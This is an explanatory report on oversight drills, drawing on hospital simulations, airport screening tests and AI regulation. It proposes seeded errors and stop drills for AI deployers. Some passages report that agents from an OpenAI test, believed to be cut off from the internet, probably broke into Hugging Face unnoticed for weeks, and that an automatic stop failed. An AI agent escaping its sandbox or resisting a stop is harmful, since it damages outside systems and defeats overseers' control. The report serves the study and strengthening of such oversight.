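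These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 26 would have helped the advisers in the Polish job centres, but it does not require a deployer to test whether its overseers catch errors or whether the stop button works. The closest the Act comes to such a duty is Article 9, which requires the developer to test that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, including human oversight. A developer could reasonably read this as a duty to test the system with people. But it would normally do so before the system reached a customer, and so before the customer's own rota, workload and contact lists could cause problems.

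Even these duties will not apply to many deployers. The Act's high-risk category for insurance covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, so a tool that recommends whether to pay flood claims would probably fall outside it.

Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models can follow an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary of the code, companies that sign must look out for serious incidents and give users and others a clear way to report them. They must report a serious incident to the authorities within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, then send updates every four weeks until they resolve it and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports must cover the chain of events, the model's part in it and the root cause.

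A two-day deadline gives a company a reason to practise, because it will struggle to meet the deadline if its staff don't know whom to tell or its logs are unusable. A team that needs the full 72 hours suggested for a proof drill would deliver a complete account a day late, although the authorities presumably accept an incomplete one at first. But the deadline has no effect until somebody recognises that an incident has happened. At OpenAI, almost eight weeks passed between the first warning sign and the discovery that its agents had probably broken into Hugging Face.

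Some readers think the code calls for more than reporting. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers based on the code and California's law, has a section on readiness to respond to serious incidents. METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the code or the law, and does not present it as a recommendation.

### California's law and the incentive to promise little

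California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. According to a summary by Anthropic, they must also report such incidents to the state within 15 days, and they face fines if they break the commitments in their own frameworks. Anthropic supported the law and, when announcing its compliance framework, praised the flexibility the law gives developers in how they carry out safety measures. That flexibility presumably lets developers choose whether to run drills.

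The fines make published commitments more credible, but they also give companies a reason to publish fewer. If a developer promises two unannounced drills a year in its framework, the state can enforce what was a voluntary practice, a risk the developer avoids by promising none. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses to comply with SB 53, contains a response plan but no drills. California could presumably fine OpenAI for ignoring the plan, but not for failing to practise it.

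There is no evidence that this is why OpenAI left drills out, and the company had given them a lower priority before the law existed. But the incentive will remain as long as each company writes its own commitments. Lawmakers could remove it by setting the same minimum number of drills for every large developer.

### Advice from data protection regulators

British data protection law gives organisations a less direct reason to test their overseers. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved, and extra safeguards apply when such a decision significantly affects someone. The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, published draft guidance on automated decisions in 2026. An organisation that relies on human reviewers so that these safeguards don't apply may one day have to show that the reviewers do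 more than click "approve". Results from seeded errors would be good evidence, though the Act does not require them.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) comes closest to recommending the drills that hospitals run. Its May 2026 checklist on human oversight recommends regular "anomaly injections", deliberate faults that test whether overseers are paying attention, wherever these would harm no one. This is in effect a reliance drill, and it only works if overseers don't know in advance which cases are false. However, the checklist is only advice, and the EDPS supervises EU institutions, not companies or national governments.

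| Rule or advice | Status | Have a plan or assign people? | Test them? | Test without warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9, 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes | Developers must test the system, but deployers need not test their staff | No |
| EU code of practice, commitment on serious incidents | Voluntary, but signing helps to show compliance | Yes, for tracking and reporting incidents | No | No |
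| California's SB 53 | Binding on large developers since January 2026 | Yes | Only if the company's own framework promises it | Only if the company's own framework promises it |
| EDPS checklist | Advice, mainly to EU institutions | Yes | Yes, with anomaly injections | In effect, yes |
| EU rules for banks (DORA) | Binding on the most important banks | Yes | Yes, for cyberattacks | Yes |

### Checklists or empirical tests?

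In a 2025 paper on compliance with human oversight rules, Langer, Lazar and Baum describe a tension between two ways regulators can check whether oversight works: checklists and empirical tests. Checklists are simple to use but may not show whether oversight is effective. Empirical tests can show this, but they take a lot of resources and their results depend heavily on the setting.

The cases of failed oversight fit this description. A checklist would have exposed the weak position of Ofqual's advisory group, but probably not the pressure on advisers in the Polish job centres.

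The insurer's reliance drill gave only a rough miss rate, and no law sets an acceptable one. If a regulator did set a limit, an insurer close to it could pass by planting errors that are easier to spot. The result would also be a poor guide to the miss rate at a hospital, or even at another insurer that gave its reviewers more time per claim.

Langer, Lazar and Baum also ask when an organisation should have to repeat its compliance tests. This is especially awkward for AI because a vendor may update a tool several times a year. Each update can change which mistakes the tool makes, so last year's catch rate may no longer apply. New reviewers or a higher daily target could also make the result outdated. Repeating the whole test after every change would be too expensive for most deployers. A small set of seeded errors after each update, with a full drill once a year, might be a workable compromise,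 but nobody seems to have tested such a schedule.

A checklist can cover tests, as the EDPS checklist does by recommending anomaly injections. A regulator could also ask every deployer of a high-risk system when its staff last stopped the system, how long it took and what they repaired afterwards. To provide these details honestly, a deployer would need to have held a drill or dealt with a real failure. The details matter because a company can answer yes to "Have you held a drill?" after an exercise in which nobody touched the controls.

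Such a rule would work better without a pass mark, given that local testing seems to have made American airport screeners look much better than they were. A deployer that had to report its faults and repairs, but faced no penalty for finding faults, would have less reason to warn staff or choose an easy scenario. It might still report very little, so the regulator would need to send its own testers now and then.

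## What harm can a surprise drill do, and how is it limited?

A surprise drill can take staff away from people who need them, leave fake supplies behind, frighten participants and make the next real alarm easier to ignore. Hospitals have reported few serious injuries from drills on working wards, but have rarely checked for them. Nobody appears to have published a record of harm from drills on AI oversight, so the hospital lessons can be applied there only by analogy.

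### Patients who are in the building at the time

*Is in situ simulation in emergency medicine safe?* (Truchot, Boucher and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 81 studies, only 33 of which assessed any aspect of safety. Twenty-four counted latent safety threats, which matters for future patients. Only two examined the effect on patients receiving care at the time, and none of the 81 measured waiting times or counted patients who left without being seen. The later Quebec study did count patients who left, but it included too few unannounced drills to settle whether they harm patients.

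In one of those two studies, from Cincinnati, four of 118 participants reported that a drill had been disruptive or had affected them badly. This count may miss some harm, because staff busy with a mannequin may not know that a patient down the corridor waited longer. In three studies, including the Cincinnati one, researchers asked about accidents and found none. But even if there were no accidents in Cincinnati's 90 drills, the true rate could be as high as about one in 30 drills.

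In *Health and safety considerations for healthcare simulation*, O'Dea, O'Connor and colleagues (2026) searched for work on the physical risks of simulation and found 16 articles, only four of them empirical. The most common concerns were simulation supplies getting mixed up with real ones (seven articles) and drills diverting staff, equipment or emergency teams from real patients (six). These counts reflect what specialists worry about and are weak evidence of how often it happens.

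When a drill takes staff away from their work, the simplest protection is to replace them. Sørensen and colleagues say that extra staff must cover for anyone called to an unannounced drill. Most of the Canadian emergency departments in *Uncovering success stories* recruited participants in advance as additional staff, and participants thought it important to be able to leave the drill at once for a real patient. The drawback is that a ward with extra staff is not running as it does on an ordinary day.

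### Fake supplies that look real

The worst documented harm from simulation materials happened outside a drill, in 2014, when some American clinics gave patients non-sterile salt water made for practising on mannequins. *Adverse Events Associated with Administration of Simulation Intravenous Fluids to Patients* (Robyn, Hunter and colleagues) reports that the clinics had ordered the bags from medical distributors without realising what they were. The only mention of simulation on the bag was in letters less than two millimetres high. Up to 45 patients may have received the salt water. Investigators learned of 25 who had adverse reactions, 11 of whom went to hospital. Two patients died, though nobody knows whether the salt water was the cause.

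The case shows what can happen when a fake closely resembles the real thing, but it cannot show how often drills lead to mix-ups, because the bags arrived through the supply chain. Robyn and colleagues also cite an earlier safety alert about a training EpiPen used during a resuscitation.

A drill can leave fake medical supplies where staff might mistake them for real ones. The simulation service at Gold Coast Health in Australia thinks the danger is greatest just after a drill, when everyone leaves for the debrief and a fake narcotic may still be on the bench (Brazil, Scott and colleagues, 2022, *Developing a simulation safety policy for translational simulation programs in healthcare*). *Simulation Safety First* (Raemer, Hannenberg and Mullen, 2018) recommends labelling every fake item and counting supplies before and after the drill, as surgical teams count their instruments.

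Labels and counts work only if somebody reads the label and does the count. Using real, in-date drugs is more reliable because there are no fake drugs to mistake for real ones. The Quebec researchers did this for everything except opioids and blood products.

### When should organisers cancel?

Bajaj, Minors and colleagues (2018), in *"No-Go Considerations" for In Situ Simulation Safety*, advise hospitals to adapt their no-go criteria, the conditions for cancelling or moving a drill, to each unit. Croft, Gerhart and colleagues (2026), in *National Emergency Department Overcrowding Scale as a Predictor*, give a concrete list from Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. Five conditions rule out a drill there:

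- the department is at "red" or "black" status, which depends on measures such as the number of patients, arrivals per hour and nurse staffing
- hospital inspectors are visiting
- a mass casualty drill is taking place
- a first responder has been seriously injured on duty
- there is a severe weather alert

A shortage of doctors or nurses counts against a drill without ruling it out.

O'Dea and colleagues consider such rules a particularly strong safeguard because they do not depend on one person's last-minute judgement. An organiser who has spent a week preparing a scenario is badly placed to decide whether the ward is too busy for it. But the St Louis staffing rule still leaves room for that judgement.

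There is little evidence that the criteria are set at the right level. Truchot and colleagues note in both their review and their Quebec study that published no-go lists rest on expert consensus. The experts may well be right, but nobody has compared the harm from drills held under strict criteria with the harm under loose ones.

In the St Louis study, the hospital planned 16 drills and cancelled six. Eight hours before the planned start, its average score on a standard crowding scale was 161 for the cancelled drills and 121 for those that went ahead. A score above 100 means "overcrowded", so many of the completed drills probably followed a crowded night. The difference was not statistically significant one or two hours before the start. With only 16 drills, the score is at best a promising way to decide earlier whether to cancel, and the study did not test whether cancelling protected anyone.

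Strict criteria for going ahead with a drill also waste a lot of preparation. *Inhospital cardiac arrest*, which appears to cover the same 36 drills as the Danish study of system errors, reports that organisers cancelled another 30. They cancelled 12 because of acutely ill patients and seven because of a lack of capacity.

### Confusing a drill with an emergency

People who do not know about a drill may respond as if it were real. At Gold Coast, security officers who were unaware of the exercise forcefully restrained an actor playing a disturbed patient. According to Raemer and colleagues, a participant at another hospital phoned the operator unnoticed, reported a cardiac arrest and made up a room number in a different building. The confusion took hours to sort out.

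Mistaking a real emergency for a drill may be more dangerous than the opposite mistake. Raemer and colleagues also describe an obstetrician, the director of a simulation centre, who called a colleague for help with two real patients who had rare emergencies. The colleague came reluctantly because she thought it was a simulation. This is an anecdote, and nobody knows how common such hesitation is, but frequent drills give people a sensible reason to hesitate.

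Gold Coast now appoints a safety officer for each drill on a ward and puts up signs. *In situ simulation safety checklist* (Brazil and Purdy, 2018) recommends telling uninvolved staff that a simulation is under way and who is responsible for safety, and encouraging patients and families to report concerns to that person. In an unannounced drill, the organisers can do most of this once the team has arrived, when it can no longer give them advance warning.

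Participants also need a way to say that something has really gone wrong. Lubin, Cruz and colleagues (2026), in *Stop play*, describe a training course in which a staff member playing a nurse fell and broke a bone in her arm. Confusion followed because there was no generally known procedure for a real injury. Their institution teaches everyone the phrase "Stop Play", which halts all activity immediately.

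### Stress, deception and consent

Some staff interviewed in Quebec feared that colleagues would judge their competence. Others thought it was healthy for people to see one another make mistakes. One senior nurse objected mainly to the timing, because the hospital had just shortened lunch breaks and was asking exhausted people to attend simulations. A kinder debrief would not fix that problem with working conditions.

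Surprise can do much more damage when people believe they are in danger themselves. On 21 December 2022, someone announced over the speakers of the Hawthorn Center, a state psychiatric hospital for children in Michigan, that two armed men were in the building and had fired shots. It was a drill, but nobody had told the patients, most of the staff or the four police agencies that answered their emergency calls, according to ClickOnDetroit's *State pays $13M settlement for unannounced active shooter drill* (2024). A lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal (2024) said people hid under desks and barricaded doors. Staff and parents described panic and terror in the lawsuits covered in Michigan Public's *Parents and employees sue after surprise active-shooter drill* (2023), and the state agreed to pay $13 million.

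The organisers did not tell people who needed to know that it was a drill in order to keep everyone safe. Police officers who expected gunmen could have shot someone. The children had no say in taking part, and the hospital could have tested its loudspeakers and door locks without making anybody fear for their life.

A fake email can cause anger too. In December 2020, the internet company GoDaddy sent its employees a phishing test that offered a $650 holiday bonus, according to the Arizona news site Copper Courier. Employees who had filled in their details learned that they had failed the test, and the company apologised after a public outcry. The message was realistic, since real criminals promise money, but it made light of money that staff may have needed in a pandemic year. An employer can avoid this without making the test too easy, because even a dull message about holiday policy worked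 well in San Diego.

Organisations can still use surprise, because staff can know that drills happen without knowing when. Elmhurst told staff about its drills in monthly emails, and the emails in the programme described in *Stroke Code From EMS to Thrombectomy* also explained the drills' purpose and the confidentiality rule. In Quebec, by contrast, Truchot and colleagues say that staff were unaware that an unannounced drill was possible, and many strongly rejected the format. The pandemic was probably a larger cause of that reaction, but the lack of warning is unlikely to have helped.

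A general warning gives people a chance to object or to ask to be left out of scenarios that would distress them. It is weaker than consent to a particular drill, especially if refusing would look bad to a manager. But patients don't consent to faulty equipment either, such as Elmhurst's wrongly packed needle kit, and if an organisation rules out all surprise drills, some of those faults will first surface during a patient's care.

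### Seeded errors that escape

The most obvious danger of a reliance drill is that a seeded error reaches a customer or patient. Suppose the insurer's hold fails for one in every 100 seeded claims, and the reviewers miss 18 seeded errors. The chance that at least one wrong decision takes effect is then about one in six. The insurer should therefore test the hold on fictitious claims first, then count the seeded claims it adds and removes each day, much as a hospital counts its fake drugs.

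The hold also delays a real customer's claim. Once the first reviewer has decided, the claim should go straight to a different reviewer, along with the tool's original recommendation.

A seeded error can cause trouble months later if it stays in the records. For example, if the vendor trains the next version of the tool on past claims, the tool may learn from recommendations that the insurer deliberately made wrong. The software can attach a label that keeps seeded claims out of training data and customers' files, but reviewers must not see the label.

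### Stopping a service that people need

In a stop drill, staff could halt more than they meant to, as sometimes happened in Google's exercises. Running the drill on a safe copy first avoids most of this risk. Before staff stop the live tool, the insurer should hold a fallback drill to find out how long they can manage without it. For the live drill itself, it should stop only as much as the test requires, set a time limit and put someone in charge of restoring the service. The IT team should also have practised switching the tool back on beforehand.

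An insurer needs its own no-go conditions. For example, it should not hold a stop drill during a real incident, when the only person who can restore the tool is away, or during a flood warning, when thousands of customers may be about to make claims.

### Real alarms that look like drills

If an AI developer holds 12 unannounced drills a year and has one real emergency, 12 of its 13 alarms are drills. An engineer woken by an alarm at three in the morning could reasonably guess that it is another drill. OpenAI's on-call staff may have had a similar problem with the alert of June 2026, though that alert came from a hacking test rather than a drill.

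The safest rule is for staff to treat every alarm as real until the control team (the small group who know about the drill) says otherwise. At least one member has to be reachable throughout the drill. The team should also warn any outsiders who might respond, such as the vendor, a regulator or the police, unless their response is part of the test and they have agreed to it.

A phrase like "Stop Play" is useful once people know they are in a drill. But reports should be taken seriously without it, because a person reporting a real failure may not know a drill is going on. The message "this is only a drill" needs more protection, since an attacker could send it to make responders stand down. Staff should check it by calling a member of the control team on a number they already have.

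### Reviewers who stop trusting good advice

People who keep finding planted mistakes may start to suspect mistakes where there are none. If the insurer's false alarms rose from 80 to 240 a day and each took five minutes to recheck, staff would spend more than 13 extra hours a day on them. The harm could be worse in a hospital, where a doctor who has grown suspicious of an AI tool may dismiss a correct warning about a bleed.

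Organisers can limit this by measuring false alarms before and during the drill, and pausing it if they exceed an agreed level. They should also tell reviewers afterwards which errors were planted, so that nobody blames the tool for them. It may help to give reviewers credit for accepting sound advice as well as for catching errors, though nobody appears to have tested this in a workplace.

### Telling people, and what to do with the results

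Participants should learn about a drill soon after it ends, preferably on the same day and from the organisers rather than from a list of those who failed. When seeding continues all year, the software can reveal each seeded error after the reviewer has made a decision, as airport X-ray systems do. If a seeded error reaches a customer, the organisation should correct it at once and explain what happened.

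The software in a reliance drill records every miss under the reviewer's name, so reviewers have more reason to fear judgement than people training on a mannequin do. Managers should not discipline anyone for a single miss, which may be bad luck. A long run of misses may justify a closer look, starting with the reviewer's workload and screen. Deliberate misconduct that a drill reveals, such as sharing a password, is a separate matter.

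### Where should nobody run a live drill?

The more serious and immediate the possible harm, the further the drill should be from real work. The limits in this table are suggestions based on the hospital safeguards, and no regulator or professional body has set them.

| If the safeguards failed | Example | Most realistic drill that seems justified |
|---|---|---|
| Someone would have to correct a minor mistake | AI summaries of internal meetings | Unannounced seeded errors in live work |
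| A customer could lose money or time, but the organisation could repair the harm | The insurer's claims tool | Unannounced seeded errors, held back before they take effect |
| Someone could be badly hurt, but there is time for another check | AI reports on head scans | Old scans of patients whose treatment is over, placed in the normal queue and blocked from current records |
| Someone could be badly hurt within seconds or minutes | An AI function in air traffic control | A simulator or an isolated copy |

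An organisation should not seed errors in live work unless it can stop them from taking effect. It should not stop a live system that people depend on for safety until it has shown that the fallback works. It should always announce scenarios that could otherwise make people believe their lives are in danger, especially when children or patients are present.

AI developers also risk a real escape if they loosen an agent's restrictions to find out whether staff would notice. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from a test that OpenAI had believed was cut off from the internet. A false alert and invented logs would test the same staff without giving a real agent a way out.

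## What do drills miss, and are their findings acted on?

Drills tend to miss weaknesses that appear only occasionally, and organisations often fail to fix the ones they find. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* (Weller, Fahey-Williams and colleagues, 2025) reports that staff at 15 New Zealand hospitals had fixed only 28% of the latent safety threats three months after the drills that exposed them. The evidence on whether organisations fix what drills find comes from hospitals and airport security, because nobody appears to have published a follow-up of AI oversight drills.

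### Rare failures

Suppose a weakness shows itself in a fraction p of drills. One drill misses it with probability 1 − p, and n independent drills all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing it at least once is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Share of drills in which the weakness shows (p) | Chance of seeing it in 12 drills | Drills needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99% | 5 |
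| 20% | 93% | 14 |
| 5% | 46% | 59 |
| 2% | 22% | 149 |

At one drill a month, 149 drills would take more than 12 years. Even the Cincinnati emergency department, which ran 90 in a year, would have needed about 20 months to run that many.

A steady flow of findings can hide this problem. If a company had 50 separate weaknesses, and each showed up in 2% of drills, the average drill would expose one. Hospitals find roughly that many per drill when they count strictly, so the programme would seem to be working well. But after 12 drills, the company would have seen only about 11 of the 50.

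The formula also holds only if somebody notices the weakness whenever it appears. If observers overlook it half the time, finding a weakness that appears in 20% of drills takes 29 drills instead of 14.

Repeating one scenario breaks the assumption that the drills are independent. Suppose one in five of the many scenarios an insurer could run would expose a certain weakness, and would do so every time. If the organisers pick a new scenario at random for each drill, 14 drills give them about a 96% chance of finding the weakness. Running one randomly chosen scenario 14 times gives them only a 20% chance, because the last 13 drills repeat the result of the first. Always using the same team or the same weekday morning causes a similar problem.

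Organisers can find a failure with far fewer drills than the formula suggests if they create the conditions for it instead of waiting for them. Suppose nobody can stop the insurer's AI tool when a particular IT manager is away, which happens on 2% of working days. Organisers would need 149 drills on random days for a 95% chance of finding this out, but only one drill if they ask the manager not to answer the phone. But they first have to suspect that the manager's absence might matter.

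### Failures that nobody thought to stage

Organisers can stage only the events they think of, and these are mostly ones that have happened before. The New Zealand programme has about 30 scenarios, all based on real cases. This makes sense in a hospital, where the same emergencies recur. It may work less well for AI systems, which can fail in ways that nobody has recorded.

*Mitigating Latent Threats Identified through an Embedded In Situ Simulation Program* provides a rare comparison of drill findings with real incidents. A children's intensive care unit in London ran 201 simulation courses over seven years and recorded 44 latent threats. Staff had reported 1,946 incidents over eight years. Of the 44 threats, 34 never appeared among the incidents, and only 24 of the incidents (about 1%) resembled a threat found in a drill.

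The small overlap is partly a point in favour of drills, as Knight and colleagues argue, because the drills found things that incident reports missed. Gaps in training made up 27% of the threats found in drills but only 1% of the incidents that the researchers could classify, presumably because few people report that they don't know how to use a defibrillator. But the drills also missed nearly everything that staff reported. Medicines accounted for 512 of the 806 classifiable incidents but only three of the 44 threats. Many of the medicine incidents were spillages or recording errors, and a simulated cardiac arrest is a poor way to find errors in drug records.

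Staff report only a minority of incidents, so neither list is complete. Some of the 34 unreported threats may have actually happened, while others may never have come close to hurting a child. At least one was a real danger. In a drill on massive bleeding, the team collected the wrong bag of blood, and before the unit's next drill on the subject, a real child received blood intended for another patient.

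Outsiders can widen the choice of scenarios. Some of the New Zealand clinicians valued visiting trainers for raising problems that local staff had not identified. An AI deployer could ask people from another department or company to write some of its scenarios, and could borrow from incidents elsewhere. The scenarios would then miss fewer failures, but they would still omit any that everyone had overlooked.

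### Recognisable drills and flattering scores

The American airport tests suggest that staff who recognise a drill can look better than they are. GAO found that TSA, the security agency, nevertheless reported its local detection rates to the White House budget office every quarter as a measure of officers' performance.

According to GAO's follow-up, TSA reviewed its tests after the audit and concluded that neither the local nor the headquarters results were reliable enough for national analysis. Having outsiders run the tests had therefore not been enough to make the results reliable nationally. By March 2020, TSA had developed a new programme at selected airports, with detailed instructions for the test objects and procedures.

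A manager who must report a score also has a reason to choose easy scenarios, just as the insurer could choose easy errors. GAO did not find that airport managers did this deliberately, but tests can also become easier by accident. About 80 local teams built their own test items, and officials acknowledged that the differences between them affected how hard the items were to detect.

Better design can reduce these problems considerably. People outside the team can set the difficulty, and organisers can exclude results from anyone they have already tested with the same item, as TSA's headquarters inspectors did. An organisation that uses drills to find faults could go further and report only the faults and repairs to senior managers, without a score.

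### Limits particular to AI

AI systems can change faster than an organisation can test them. If the insurer holds four drills a year and its vendor updates the tool every three months, each version gets one drill. A weakness that exists only in one version and appears in 20% of drills then has an 80% chance of going undetected before the next update. Staff routines change too. Reviewers who checked every policy in January may have stopped by June because the tool has nearly always been right. Faults in contact lists and permissions are more likely to remain after an update, which makes them better targets for a full drill.

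Speed is harder to deal with, because practice might save a few minutes but won't make people respond in milliseconds. If 1,000 AI agents each take ten actions a minute, a team that stops them within five minutes has still allowed 50,000 actions. The company can still learn from the drill how much damage could happen before anyone intervenes, and so whether it needs an automatic stop. It should then test that stop, since OpenAI's failed to end a training run in September 2026.

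Even an attentive overseer may be unable to judge an AI's output. A long program or a specialised scientific argument can contain an error that nobody in the organisation would recognise. Planted errors cannot fully measure this weakness, because organisers can plant only errors that somebody understands. Reviewers who catch 70% of the planted errors might catch almost none of the errors that are too difficult for them to understand.

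Organisers can use a drill to find out whether reviewers missed errors because they weren't paying attention or because they couldn't recognise them. After the drill, organisers can return the outputs that reviewers wrongly approved, tell them that each contains an error, and give them unlimited time to find it. If the reviewers still can't find the errors, reminding them to concentrate won't help. The organisation needs a different check, such as a specialist or an automated test, or it should stop relying on AI for that task.

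### How many findings do hospitals repair?

The New Zealand courses took place between May 2022 and May 2024, mostly in emergency departments. Each included three simulations in the hospital's own rooms. A local clinician, called the convenor, recorded the threats and reported three months later which ones the hospital had resolved.

| Kind of threat | Found | Resolved after three months |
|---|---|---|
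| Equipment | 46 | 22 (48%) |
| Environment, such as room layout | 33 | 14 (42%) |
| Organisation | 19 | 6 (32%) |
| Tasks | 51 | 14 (27%) |
| Staff | 47 | 11 (23%) |
| Teamwork | 77 | 9 (12%) |
| Other | 5 | 2 (40%) |
| All | 278 | 78 (28%) |

The true repair rate may be lower. The convenors reported 885 threats from 67 courses, but the researchers obtained follow-up reports for only 20 of the courses. If hospitals had repaired none of the other 607 threats, the rate would be 9%. That assumption is extreme, but convenors who had achieved nothing had less reason to reply. However, three months is a short time to redesign a room or hire staff, and it is hard to say when a teamwork problem is "resolved".

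Hospitals were not significantly more likely to fix the more dangerous threats. Five researchers scored each threat for likelihood and severity. Hospitals had resolved 32% of the threats rated extreme, 30% of those rated high and 26% of those rated moderate. Factors other than danger seem to have determined which threats staff fixed, though the hospitals never saw the researchers' scores.

Interviews with 15 convenors of hospital drills suggest that findings were acted on mostly when the convenors could make the repair themselves. They could move equipment, put up a sign or arrange a training session, but they struggled when another department had to agree. One nurse asked the head of radiology about lead aprons and got no reply. Another clinician said that problems communicating with the blood bank came up every time, but that solving them seemed too hard. When the chief medical officer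 convened the drills, findings reached the hospital board quickly.

This would also explain why larger hospitals repaired less. Weller and colleagues estimate that the odds of repair fell by about 20% for every extra 100 beds, although the data are also compatible with almost no effect. Convenors in small hospitals said they had fewer people to persuade.

If AI organisations follow the same pattern, they will fail to fix some of the most important problems they find in drills. Giving a night-shift engineer the authority to stop a profitable product is harder than correcting a wrong phone number. Escalation also usually involves more than one department, and a deployer may end up depending on a vendor it has little influence over.

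### Following up, and checking that repairs last

St-Onge-St-Hilaire, Lawton and colleagues (2025), in *Outreach simulation for system improvement*, report a higher repair rate in Queensland, Australia. Their travelling team trains hospital staff to treat critically ill children. The trainers kept seeing the same problems on return visits, so in 2023 they started to record and follow up every latent threat.

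During each course, participants wrote problems on sticky notes. At the end they agreed on solutions and named local staff to pursue them. The hospital then received a two-page summary, and the trainers later phoned or emailed to ask what had changed. Participants identified 242 problems across the 40 courses. At follow-up, hospitals had resolved 45.5% and were still working on another 44.6%. The follow-up took an average of 47 minutes per course, which is little time compared with running the course.

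The process probably helped, but a direct comparison with New Zealand overstates its effect. The Queensland trainers planned to follow up after three months but typically took more than five, which gave hospitals extra time. Two-thirds of the problems found in Queensland concerned equipment or drug safety, whereas equipment accounted for only a sixth of the New Zealand threats. The trainers also had no comparison group of hospitals that received the course without the follow-up.

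The London unit was better still at responding to its findings, making 43 improvements for 44 threats. It also acted differently after drills than after real incidents. About half of the incident reports had no action plan, and 62% of the plans in the rest were messages to staff, such as reminders and emails. After drills, only two of the 43 improvements were messages, while 24 changed equipment or other resources. Staff may have been keener to make proper repairs because they had just watched the problem happen, but with only 44 threats in seven years, they could also give each one far more attention than each incident report.

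Of the 44 threats, 32 did not recur after the improvements. This is limited evidence that the improvements worked, because a rare threat might not have recurred anyway. If a threat has a 1 in 200 chance of appearing in each course, there is a 61% chance that it will not appear in the 100 courses after a repair, even if the repair did nothing.

Some repairs failed. One drill revealed that the unit had run out of a particular line for monitoring patients' breathing. Staff changed how they ordered stock, but three similar shortages later occurred in real care. In another drill, staff could not reach the on-call consultants through the switchboard, so the unit gave the nurse in charge a mobile phone with their numbers. A later drill showed that staff still could not reach other essential people. The unit added more numbers, and the problem did not return. Checking that the nurse had received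 the phone would not have revealed the missing numbers.

### Do drills improve real outcomes?

There is little good evidence that simulation improves patient outcomes. Zanin, Poletto and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes*, reviewed research on intensive care for children and newborns. They screened 1,231 publications and found only 16 suitable studies, three of them randomised trials. They judged the other 13 to be at serious or critical risk of bias, including the study that linked more practice drills to better survival after cardiac arrest.

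Larger and more careful studies tended to find less benefit from training. In a randomised trial covering 87,204 births in Scotland, training maternity staff did not significantly reduce the share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth. A trial in Mexico found 40% fewer newborn deaths eight months after training, but the benefit did not last. In California, a year of in situ simulation did not significantly change how many very small babies survived without chronic lung disease.

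Most of these studies tested whether training helped, not whether finding and fixing latent failures did. In one exception, a New York hospital used 30-minute simulations to address latent threats during an outbreak of MRSA, an antibiotic-resistant bacterium. Staff cleaned their hands more often, and no new patient picked up the bacterium for six months. But the study covered only 18 patients with MRSA, and outbreaks can end for other reasons. *The Impact of Multidisciplinary In Situ Simulation-Based Team Training*, a review about operating theatres, also reports that studies have failed to show that in situ training alone improves safety.

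Drills may still be useful despite these results. Deaths are rare enough that a study needs a huge number of patients to detect a change, and hospitals often introduce training alongside new equipment or rules, which makes the effect of the training hard to isolate. St-Onge-St-Hilaire and colleagues argue that simulation programmes waste resources when they try to prove an effect on patients, and should measure changes to the hospital instead. That seems sensible, although it also suits people who run these programmes and want to avoid a trial with disappointing results.

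AI organisations would find it even harder to prove that drills help. A company with one serious incident every five years might need decades to discover that drills had halved the rate. It could find out much sooner whether a repair had removed a fault, but this would not show how much harm the fault would have caused.

### From a finding to a repair

Hospitals have no agreed method for fixing the problems found in drills. *Position Statement*, a guide by Washock, Nimmo and colleagues for the Society for Simulation in Healthcare, describes a literature search that found no published standards for recording, reporting and fixing latent threats. A survey of members who run in situ simulations found that their practice varied widely.

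The guide proposes three levels of practice. Suppose a drill finds a dead battery in a video laryngoscope, a camera used to place a breathing tube. At the basic level, staff replace the battery and later check that the device switches on. At the middle level, they run another simulation to see whether colleagues check the device before each shift. At the highest level, the hospital tests how it stocks and charges such devices and what staff do when one fails. Moving beyond the basic level makes sense because replacing the battery doesn't fix the cause of the problem. But the recommendations are expert advice, and the guide does not show that hospitals at the highest level fix more threats.

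Airport security shows how repairs can be delayed when they have no deadline. GAO found that three of the nine weaknesses TSA's inspectors had submitted went four, five and seven months before anyone took responsibility for them. The office in charge set no timetable and had no procedure for escalating late repairs. Officials blamed some delays on changes in leadership and staff. GAO's *Transportation Security* (2008) had already reported that the agency could do better at fixing weaknesses found in covert tests.

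A working process needs a named owner, a deadline, a retest and a report to someone who can pay for the repair. For the three faults in the insurer's unannounced drill, it might look like this:

| Fault | Owner | Deadline | Retest | Who can pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads reviewers' rejection comments | Head of claims quality | One week | Add a comment to a fictitious claim and time the response | Claims director |
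| The operations manager has no deputy | Claims director | Two weeks | Have the deputy stop a safe copy while the manager is away | Chief operating officer |
| The IT team's list omits a copy of the tool | Head of IT | One month | Stop the tool, then send a test claim by every route | Chief operating officer |

The owner should be one person, even if several departments have to help. If the owner misses the deadline, the matter should go automatically to the person who can pay for the repair. That person can decide that the repair costs too much, but should then accept the risk in writing and set a date to reconsider. For faults inside the vendor's product, the insurer also needs a named contact at the vendor and, ideally, a repair deadline in the contract.

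Someone other than the owner should run the retest, because the New Zealand and Queensland repair rates both relied on what local staff said they had done. The retest should also recreate the conditions in which the fault appeared. A weakness that appears in 20% of drills has an 80% chance of not appearing in the next one, even if nobody has fixed it.

Repairs take longer than drills, so the list of open faults can easily grow. An insurer with 40 open faults would probably gain more from fixing the worst ten than from holding another drill.
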